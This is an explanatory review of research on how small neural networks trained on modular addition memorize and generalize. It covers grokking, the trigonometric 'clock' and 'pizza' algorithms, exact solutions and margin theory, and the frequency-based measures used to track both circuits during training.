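# Memorizing and Generalizing Circuits in Neural Networks Trained on Algorithmic Tasks

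## Why study memorization and generalization in networks trained on modular arithmetic?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. The weights can store each answer separately, as a lookup table does, which is called memorization, or they can carry out a calculation that follows the rule behind the examples, which is called generalization. Researchers usually tell the two apart by testing the network on examples left out of training. Since 2022, a line of work has looked for both mechanisms in the weights themselves, mostly in very small networks and mostly on one task, modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number such as 97 or 113.

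### The task

Modular addition uses the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a fixed number called the modulus. The modular sum of two of these numbers is their ordinary sum, minus p if that sum is at least p. With p = 113, 50 + 40 is 90, but 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. The whole task fits in a table with p rows and p columns, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries when p = 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a set-up that several later papers borrow. They trained on a random 30% of the table, so D, the number of training examples, is about 3,830. They tested on the remaining 8,940 or so sums.

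The network receives each number as a "one-hot" vector. The vector for 57 is a list of 113 entries with a one in the place reserved for 57 and zeros everywhere else, so nothing in it indicates that 57 comes after 56 or is larger than 12. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that withheld pairs are not near the training pairs in any straightforward sense, so there is no particular reason for a memorizing solution to get their sums modulo 113 right. By contrast, a network that has stored many photographs of cats may do fairly well on a new cat, because the new picture resembles the old ones.

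### Networks, scores and penalties

Two kinds of network recur in this literature. The simpler is the two-layer perceptron, which computes

$$f(a,b) = W\,\phi(U e_a + V e_b).$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the one-hot vectors for the two inputs. The matrices U and V map each vector to a list of M numbers, one per hidden unit, and the network adds the two lists. It then applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry, for instance squaring it or replacing negative values with zero (ReLU). Finally, W combines the results into p outputs. Such a network has 3Mp weights (Gromov, 2023, *Grokking modular arithmetic*). With p = 113 and 512 hidden units, the number of parameters N is 173,568, or about 45 for every training example in the 30% split, which is more than enough to store a table of answers.

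The other kind is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. Nanda and colleagues trained one that takes three symbols as input, "a", "b" and "=". An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which move information between positions, bring the vectors for a and b together at the equals sign. A layer of 512 ReLU units then processes the result much as the perceptron does.

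Each network outputs p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Most of the experiments train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. A network that assigns equal probability to 113 possible answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7.

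The loss can keep falling after every answer is correct. If the correct logit exceeds each of the other 112 by a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + 112e<sup>−m</sup>). This is about 0.005 for a margin of 10 and about 0.0000002 for a margin of 20, though accuracy is 100% in both cases. The easy way to widen the margin is to make the weights larger.

Weight decay pushes the other way. The overall size of the weights is the parameter norm ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of their squares, and weight decay in effect adds a penalty on its square, so that training minimizes

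$$\text{cross-entropy} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At any resting point of training the two pressures must balance, as Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain. A network that already answers every training example correctly can thus still be a long way from rest, and its weights may go on changing for a very long time while its training accuracy stays fixed at 100%.

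### Two mechanisms behind the same answers

The word "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them. One of their examples was a group of curve-detecting units, which a vision network builds from earlier units that detect lines and simpler curves. Varma and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and this looser sense is enough for most research on modular arithmetic. A memorizing circuit stores the training examples, so it answers those correctly and fails on the rest. A generalizing circuit computes the rule (for modular addition, by a trigonometric method), so it answers the rest correctly too.

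Memorization and generalization are indistinguishable on the training examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with sums modulo 5. If the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 4 = 0, a lookup table and addition both reproduce these sums. They differ only on sums outside the training set, such as 2 + 4, where addition gives 1 and the table has no entry.

A network that fits its training data well has not necessarily found a regularity in it. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, a 2016 paper, showed this for image classifiers. Its experiments replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The networks still fit the training data perfectly, although there was no rule to learn.

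Test accuracy is better evidence, but in most applications it is not conclusive either. Unseen photographs or sentences share local patterns with those in the training set, so a high score may reflect a shortcut instead of a rule, as Liu and Lu (2026) observe in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) add in *To grok or not to grok* that a network may have both memorized and generalized, which can't be determined from a single accuracy figure.

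Modular addition removes most of these difficulties. Researchers know the rule exactly, and for some networks they can write down weights that implement it, so they know what a generalizing circuit could look like before they search for one. The test set is every entry in the addition table that wasn't used for training, so researchers can test every unseen case, whereas a language model's developers can only test a sample. Zhao points out that the training and test sets are both random draws from the same finite list, which rules out a common explanation for failure, that the test data differ in kind from the training data.

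The task also provides a clean control. Replacing the training answers with random ones removes the rule, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. Varma and colleagues train on completely random answers to obtain networks that contain only a memorizing circuit. There are p<sup>p²</sup> ways to fill a p × p table with numbers from 0 to p − 1, and addition is one of the rare ones that follow a rule. Gromov notes that the overwhelming majority are random, with no pattern that could help predict a missing entry.

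### The discovery of grokking

These tables drew attention because of an oddity in the timing. Power, Burda and colleagues (January 2022) reported experiments on a range of such tables in *Grokking*. Most used arithmetic modulo 97, and some used the composition of permutations of five objects, a structure called S5. Their network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters. They compared its task to solving a Sudoku, since the network is given some entries of a table of abstract symbols and has to fill in the rest.

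Power and colleagues' best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Accuracy on the held-out half stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. The loss on the held-out half rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, which is normally taken as a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop training, and then it fell. They named the effect "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

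The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing depends heavily on the amount of data. On the S5 table, with between 25% and 30% of the entries in training, removing one percentage point of the entries raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Over those five points, the time increased by a factor of between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed and, if anything, fell. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together, so there was no grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw the same on modular addition. Grokking in the strict sense therefore requires a long interval between fitting and generalizing, and Zhao warns against using the word for every late improvement in a test score.

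The network did not generalize on every table. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it fitted the training data but never generalized before training ended, even with 95% of the entries in the training set. This operation has an exact formula, so the existence of a rule does not guarantee that training will find it.

Weight decay played a less consistent role in this first paper than later accounts suggest. Power and colleagues compared several training methods on S5 and found weight decay the most helpful. It more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives, so they used it in most of their other experiments. But they deliberately left it out of the famous division run to show how late generalization can begin. The transformers later trained by Nanda and colleagues generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data with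 weight decay, but failed to generalize without it or some substitute for it. Gromov, however, obtained grokking in a two-layer perceptron with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no penalty on the weights. Weight decay makes grokking faster and possible with less data, but it is harder to say whether any part of the effect strictly requires it.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) reproduced the basic curve with a two-layer perceptron trained on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the 9,409 sums. The network fitted the training set by step 1,000 and reached 99% accuracy on the test set at step 33,000. The delay varied widely over five random starting points, from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one run had still not generalized after 400,000. Architecture mattered less than one might expect. With settings suited to each, transformers took 50,800 steps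 on average and four-layer perceptrons took 45,600. Weight decay mattered a great deal, and either too much or too little prevented grokking.

Before it generalized, the two-layer perceptron scored about 20% on the test set. Manir and Rupa describe this as near chance, although random guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%. Symmetry probably explains the difference. The perceptron first adds the vectors for a and b, so it always gives 5 + 3 the same answer as 3 + 5, and about a fifth of the unseen sums are reversed versions of sums in the training set. When the architecture already has part of the rule built in, a network can get some unseen examples right using memorized answers, so a test score somewhat above chance is weak evidence for a generalizing circuit.

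### Replacement or competition

The curves alone don't show whether the network only memorizes until it finds the rule late in training, or develops the rule alongside the memorized answers. Varma and colleagues propose that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit coexist in the network and both contribute to its logits. In their account, the memorizing circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly but produces large logits from smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts strength towards it. Test accuracy rises once the generalizing circuit dominates the output.

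In the original experiments, Power and colleagues gave up to 1,000 training examples wrong answers, and the network fitted those too while generalizing about as well as before. This is hard to do with only a memorizing or only a generalizing mechanism, which hints that the network used both. Recent accounts still describe a competition, but not always between these two mechanisms. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide grokking into one stage of memorization and two of generalization, and attribute the sequence to competition between lowering the loss and shrinking the weights.

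The proposal is that a lookup table and an algorithm coexist in one set of weights and compete to determine the output. These two claims need separate evidence, because a network could contain both mechanisms without either one weakening the other.

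## What does each circuit compute?

The generalizing circuit for modular addition works with angles, much like adding hours on a clock face. Researchers understand this method almost down to the individual weights, but most of what they know about how networks store answers comes from hand-built networks and toy models.

### Adding numbers as angles

Suppose the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, so that a has the angle 2πa/p. Adding the angles of a and b and ignoring full turns gives the angle of their modular sum, because a full turn is p steps. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer had learned to add angles this way on several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, the number a has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, so counting from 0 to p goes around the circle k times.

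The network works with coordinates, so it needs trigonometric identities to add angles. Its embedding matrix supplies the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. With x standing for $w_k a$ and y for $w_k b$, the attention heads and the ReLU layer then combine them as follows:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\,\cos y + \cos x\,\sin y$$

The last matrices compare the result with every possible answer c, whose angle is $z = w_k c$:

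$$\cos(x+y-z) = \cos(x+y)\,\cos z + \sin(x+y)\,\sin z$$

This last step is only a weighted sum, since the cosine and sine of $w_k c$ are constants that can be stored in the weights. When p is prime, the result, $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. The network sums these cosines over its key frequencies, the few values of k it uses, to get the logit for c.

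A network built mostly from weighted sums can't easily multiply two inputs, and in the transformer, attention does much of this multiplication. A head's attention weights vary with a and b roughly as a wave of one frequency, and the vectors it moves also contain waves of that frequency, so multiplying the weights by the vectors gives products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, two of the four heads did this, and the other two mostly amplified the embeddings.

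As an example, take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the right answer is 1. On the circle of frequency 1, the number 3 has an angle of 154.3° and 5 has an angle of 257.1°. They add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle of the number 1. The logits from the three possible frequencies are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
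| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.62, a gap of only 0.38. Adding the scores from all three circles widens the gap, because every wrong answer scores fairly high on one circle and low on the other two. The right answer then totals 3, and each wrong answer totals −0.5.

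One circle works much less well when p = 113. With the lowest frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.9985, a gap of about 0.0015. Using a single higher frequency doesn't widen the gap; it only changes which wrong answers score highest. For k = 14, they are 8 places from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. But at k = 35, those same wrong answers score −0.99. Adding the cosines for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 places away, about 2.6. To reach a margin of 10, a single cosine would have to be multiplied by about 6,500, but the sum of the five by only about 4.

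### Evidence that a trained network does this

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had six strong frequencies in its embedding matrix, but its later layers made significant use of only five, called the key frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the ReLU layer, a formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance. The matrix from this layer to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. A weighted sum of five terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits across all inputs and answers.

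Periodic weights could still be a by-product of some other computation. To check, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the trained network, a procedure called ablation, and measured the loss again:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
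| Remove everything from the logits except the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten key directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Without the ten key directions, the network does worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of about 4.7. Removing everything except those directions improves the network's performance, so the rest contributes nothing useful to the answers. Nanda and colleagues later turned these two ablations into measures for tracking each circuit during training.

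Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, behaved the same way, though each had only three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. The cosine formula is a good description of what these networks compute, but it fits some variants less closely than the main example. One network trained on 80% of the addition table used two frequencies, and the formula explained only 64% of the variance in its logits, even though the network got almost every sum right.

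### An exact solution

If the nonlinearity φ is squaring, one can write down the two-layer perceptron's weights directly. Gromov gave every hidden neuron a frequency k and two phases, α and β, which shift its waves along the number line. The neuron's weight for the first input, a, is $\cos(w_k a + \alpha)$, its weight for the second, b, is $\cos(w_k b + \beta)$, and its weight to the answer c is $\cos(w_k c + \alpha + \beta)$.

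The neuron adds its two input weights and squares the total. Squaring a sum x + y produces the term 2xy, which supplies the multiplication that the transformer gets from attention:

$$2\cos(w_k a+\alpha)\cos(w_k b+\beta) = \cos(w_k(a+b)+\alpha+\beta) + \cos(w_k(a-b)+\alpha-\beta)$$

Multiplying the first term on the right by the output weight gives

$$\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + \tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b+c)+2\alpha+2\beta).$$

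The term containing a + b − c no longer depends on the phases, but the neuron's other terms still do. If many neurons share a frequency and have random phases, the a + b − c terms add up and the others largely cancel, more completely as the number of neurons grows. Gromov found that ordinary training produces almost the same weights, with each neuron's output phase approximately equal to the sum of its input phases. The trained phases cancel the unwanted terms better than random ones do.

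Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, made the solution exact and proved that it is the best one in a particular sense. They define the margin as the right logit minus the highest wrong logit, taken at the entry of the table where this difference is smallest. They then ask which network of a given weight size has the largest margin. For a prime p and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, or 448 when p = 113, the largest possible margin is

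$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)},$$

which is about 0.00023 for p = 113 and a weight size of 1. In every network that reaches it, each active neuron uses a single frequency and obeys the phase rule, and the neurons together use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

The proof gives a reason for neurons to specialize in one frequency. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the neuron's three sets of weights. Suppose a neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies without changing its total size. Each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls by a factor of about 2.8, and the two products add up to about 71% of the original.

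Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 71, and its margin approached the theoretical maximum. They also proved a similar result for some other tables, including the one Power and colleagues used for composing permutations of five objects, with matrices in place of angles. The theorem measures weight size by the sum of the cubes of the neurons' norms, not by the parameter norm used in ordinary weight decay. More importantly, it assumes that training covers the whole table. The theorem therefore explains why a network that must get every entry right would use waves, but not why a network trained on 30% of the entries would learn a method that also works on the rest.

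The theorem also doesn't describe how training reaches the waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for small weights early in training. Earlier explanations assumed that the weights should be described as waves, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the waves from statistics of the training examples. In their equations, each frequency inside a neuron develops almost independently of the others. Its strength in one set of weights grows in proportion to the product of its strengths in the other two, so a small initial advantage quickly becomes a large one. The frequency with the best random start comes to dominate the neuron, and its phases align as it does. Neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough to overcome weight decay shrink towards zero. In the paper's experiments, most neurons shrank, and the few that grew were strongly periodic.

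### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found and showed that similar networks can use a different one. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, and in some they fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input, which removed the easiest way to multiply. These networks still learned to add, and their embeddings still formed circles.

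Where a clock adds the two angles, a "pizza" takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. The coordinates of this midpoint are

$$\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\,\bigl(\cos(w_k(a+b)/2),\ \sin(w_k(a+b)/2)\bigr).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so finding the answer amounts to finding the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint. The line's direction gives half the angle of a + b, but the midpoint can fall on either side of the center. Absolute values take care of both problems. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so it doubles the angle and is the same on both sides, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The resulting logit is

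$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The pizza formula differs from the clock formula only by the factor in front, which depends on how far apart a and b are. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, this factor is 0.62 at frequency 1, 0.22 at frequency 2 and 0.90 at frequency 3. When two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is close to the center and the circle provides almost no information. Pizza networks therefore need several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles it was 91%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

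The logits provide the clearest evidence that these are different computations. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and found that the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Removing whole frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did, would not reveal the difference, because both computations fail without their key frequencies.

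The method a network learns depends on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention a network kept, from none to all of it. Networks that kept little learned the pizza method, those that kept a lot learned the clock method, and the boundary between the two was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock method. Some networks may have used one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

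Many networks fitted neither description. By the paper's criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The criterion is strict, though, because it requires each of the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to be a wave of one frequency. If two frequencies are equally strong, those directions can mix them, and the embedding then fails even if each neuron later picks out a single frequency.

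### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, the pizza and the perceptron's solution are versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which states that a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

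This doesn't work directly for a prime such as 59 or 113, because it has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact sets with approximate ones. A neuron of frequency k responds to numbers that lie close together on the circle of that frequency, though they may be far apart in counting order. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer to an approximate set of candidates, and a handful of frequencies are enough to identify it.

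They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs. If it chooses K of them at random and weights them equally, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats all the others by more than δK, provided that

$$K > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

With p = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. The number grows with the logarithm of p, so a modulus a hundred times larger requires only eight. This is consistent with the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained, most of which had three to five key frequencies. The best solution in Morwani and colleagues uses every frequency, but this apparent conflict can be explained by architecture. A perceptron with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learns all the frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number. The number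 of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve across clocks, pizzas and perceptrons, for both prime and composite moduli.

McCracken and colleagues unify the clock, pizza and perceptron solutions in terms of which numbers a neuron responds to and how the frequencies combine. After they relabeled the numbers to bring every neuron to the same frequency, neurons from all three solutions looked alike. But they describe their algorithm as a template that leaves room for different implementations. A clock still multiplies where a pizza takes absolute values, and the pizza does worse on numbers that lie opposite each other. The shared template probably matters more than these differences for how the solutions compete with memorization, since every version reuses a small set of waves for all p² sums.

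### Building a lookup table from neurons

A memorizing circuit can store each answer separately, without using waves. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input weight of 1 for a = 3, another of 1 for b = 5, zeros elsewhere, and a bias of −1. For 3 + 5 it outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one input matches, the result is 0, and if neither matches, it is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore responds only to this pair, and a single output weight can connect it to the stored answer. Memorizing a whole table this way takes one neuron per entry.

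Morwani and colleagues give a version for squared activations, which takes two neurons per pair. Both have a weight of 1 for the stored a. One has a weight of 1 for the stored b and the other has −1. The network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and divides by 4. For the stored pair, the result is

$$\tfrac14\left[(1+1)^2-(1-1)^2\right] = 1.$$

If only one number matches, each neuron outputs 1, so the difference is zero. The full table for p = 113 takes 2 × 12,769 = 25,538 neurons, compared with 448 for the solution with waves.

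If the table contains only the training pairs, every logit is zero for any other pair. Even a table of all the sums has a smaller margin than the wave solution. With its weights balanced as favorably as possible, the table has a margin of about 0.00003 for a weight size of 1, roughly an eighth of the maximum that Morwani and colleagues calculated.

The table's weights also look different when broken down into waves. A vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere contains every frequency in equal strength. For p = 113, there are 56 frequencies besides the constant term, so any five account for only about 9% of the vector's non-constant part. Removing five frequencies would therefore destroy a circuit built on them but leave most of a lookup table intact.

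Nanda and colleagues relied on this contrast when they designed their measures, but they only expected memorizing circuits to look this way and had not reverse-engineered one. Their network could not have used one neuron per pair, because it had 512 neurons for about 3,830 training examples. On average, each neuron would have had to help store at least seven answers.

### How toy models store single examples

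A network can fit in more examples by storing them in overlapping patterns. Researchers call it "superposition" when a network represents more things than it has dimensions. This works best when few of those things occur at the same time, so it suits stored examples very well, because a network normally receives only one input at a time. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) looked for examples stored this way in a toy model.

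Each input to the model was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which about ten were nonzero. The model was trained to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Two numbers can't hold 10,000 features, so the model kept only some of the information, and what it kept depended on the number of training examples, D.

Henighan and colleagues plotted the features and the training examples in the two-dimensional space. With few examples, the features were scattered without order, while the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each. The model was storing whole examples instead of features. With thousands of examples, it stored features instead. Five of them formed a pentagon, and the model largely left out the remaining 9,995. Between these two regimes, the geometry was messy and the loss on new inputs was higher than in either.

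Storing examples at the corners of a polygon requires larger weights as the number of corners, D, grows. If the corners lie at distance 1 from the center, the model has to use the difference between 1 and cos(2π/D) to respond to one corner and ignore the next. This difference is 0.69 for 5 corners and 0.02 for 30. The same kind of shrinking gap makes a single circle inadequate for addition modulo 113. The model can only compensate for the smaller difference by moving the corners outwards. In the experiments, the points did move outwards, and their distance from the center peaked at around 30 examples.

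Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the main pattern in a commentary published with the paper, although his models began to represent features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He found that this transition depended on how often each feature appeared in the data, with about ten appearances being enough in these small models, and that changing the weight decay did not move it. In another test with 30,000 examples, he repeated one example five times. The model kept four general features and used the fifth corner of the pentagon for the repeated example, so stored data and general features shared the same two dimensions. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, repeated most of the experiments with a tenth of the features and got similar results.

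Henighan and colleagues call their explanation naive and leave open whether it applies to real networks. When their toy model has far fewer examples than features, it can place each example anywhere. By contrast, a perceptron that adds numbers modulo 113 has only 226 input vectors, one for each value of a and of b, and these fix the positions of all 3,830 training pairs before the nonlinearity. It can't move the pair (3, 5) without also moving every other pair that has a 3 or a 5 in the same place. The perceptron probably stores pairs in some overlapping form, because it has too few neurons to store them separately, but it can't arrange them in a simple polygon.

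### Memorizing circuits in trained networks

Far less is known about how trained networks memorize than about how they generalize. Researchers have formulas for the generalizing circuit's weights, proofs that those formulas work and ablations that confirm them. None of these works provides a comparable formula for a memorizing circuit that training produced. Morwani and colleagues include their lookup table only to show that other solutions exist, and they say that it does not behave like the solutions that standard training reaches. Doshi and colleagues identify memorizing neurons by their lack of a dominant frequency, which distinguishes them from generalizing neurons but does not explain how they store an answer.

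Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU perceptrons on modular addition with label noise (some training answers were deliberately wrong) and split each neuron's weights into its strongest frequency and everything else. The strongest frequencies encoded the rule, and the rest accounted for most of the network's fit to the wrong answers. We would expect this if stored answers spread over many frequencies.

Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU after training, either with squaring or with a mirror-image ReLU that keeps only negative values. The network's accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or improved, while its accuracy on the wrong answers it had memorized fell. The rule evidently does not depend on the exact shape of the nonlinearity, but the memorized answers do. This would make sense if memorization relies on small differences in where each neuron switches on, which squaring would remove, but Liu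 and Lu do not trace how any particular answer is stored.

Researchers mostly identify the memorizing circuit by removing the part of the network that matches the known algorithm and treating the remainder as memorization. But the remainder can include other things. In the ReLU network that Morwani and colleagues trained, a typical neuron had about 90% of the power of its input weights in a single frequency, compared with almost 100% with a squaring activation. The other 10% or so could be stored answers or part of how a ReLU neuron carries out the rule.

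## How do we know that both circuits are present at the same time during training?

Researchers can't tell from accuracy curves whether a network is a pure lookup table or already contains most of a generalizing circuit, so they have to look inside it. They usually save copies of the network during training, identify the generalizing circuit in the finished network, and then look for it in the earlier copies.

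### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues tested for both circuits with two measures based on the logits. For each possible answer c, the logits form a table with one number for every pair of inputs a and b, and a Fourier transform splits this table into waves in a and b. Restricted loss is the loss after removing every wave except the constant term and the 20 terms for the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. They computed excluded loss on the training examples only, because memorized answers don't help with other sums.

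If the restricted loss is low, the trigonometric algorithm already works. A low excluded loss means the network can answer its training examples without that algorithm. This second inference assumes that the network spreads its stored answers over many frequencies, as a plain lookup table does. In a table that holds a random 30% of the sums modulo 113, removing five frequencies lowers the logit of each stored answer by only about 3%.

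### The algorithm forms before test accuracy rises

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the curves show three phases of training. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and in this experiment the weights are updated once per epoch.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
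| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During memorization, the network learns its training sums without the frequencies it will later depend on. For the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test curves barely move, but excluded loss rises because the answers to the training examples depend more and more on the key frequencies. Over the same period, the five cosines in the logits grow smoothly and the sum of the squared weights falls.

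Test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, when the sum of the squared weights also falls sharply and the weights become concentrated in a few frequencies much faster than before. The algorithm is therefore largely in place well before test accuracy jumps, and the jump comes while weight decay is removing the remaining stored answers.

A made-up example shows how gradual changes can produce a jump. Suppose that on an unseen sum, the algorithm puts the right answer 6 points ahead of the others, but leftovers from stored answers add 10 points to a wrong one, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the algorithm's lead grows to 9 points and the leftovers shrink to 8, the network gets it right, although neither contribution has changed much. On a training sum, the algorithm and the stored answer both add points to the right answer, so training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

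Most of the rise in excluded loss happens before cleanup begins at epoch 9,400, so the stored answers must already have lost much of their ability to handle the training examples alone by then. Cleanup probably mostly removes their remaining interference on unseen sums.

Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks from different random starting points, and these went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. A two-layer transformer also showed a fairly smooth change in excluded loss before it generalized. When they trained a network without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, even after long training, which suggests that the network did not form the algorithm.

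### How far the frequency measures can be trusted

The measures use key frequencies identified from the finished network. If a network used another frequency for a while and then dropped it, excluded loss would count that part of the algorithm as memorization. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't require choosing key frequencies, in which they removed each of the 56 frequencies in turn and recorded the highest resulting loss. The curves looked broadly similar.

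A less obvious problem is that the filter used to compute restricted loss can itself generalize to some extent. The algorithm's output consists of waves in a + b, and extracting them means averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum, which carries stored answers over to pairs the network has never seen. If the filter were applied to a lookup table containing 30% of the pairs, it would leave a copy of the cosine formula about 3% as strong as the stored logits. This copy would often give the right answer for an unseen pair.

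The accuracy of the filtered network is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the rule. Restricted loss is much harder to lower in this way because it depends on the size of the margins. If the table's stored logits were 20, its restricted loss would be about 4.2, close to the 4.7 from guessing. In the trained transformer, restricted loss was still high when memorization was complete, and the stored answers weakened afterwards. The later fall in restricted loss must therefore come mainly from the growth of the algorithm.

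Finally, the measures split the network's outputs, not its weights. Any table of logits can be split into waves, so the split can't show that different weights produce the two parts. Liu and Lu provide some evidence that they do, because their frequency filter separated the rule from most of the memorized wrong answers in the weights themselves. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, keeping only each neuron's strongest frequency gave almost perfect accuracy on unseen sums.

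This is good evidence that one set of weights can hold both mechanisms. But the outputs of the filtered parts do not add up to the original network's output, because each neuron in the original applies its nonlinearity to the sum of the parts. These networks also had to keep memorizing to fit the wrong answers in their training data. A network trained only on correct answers no longer needs to memorize once it has learned the rule, so the result does not show how long memorized answers last in ordinary training.

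### The same curves for permutations

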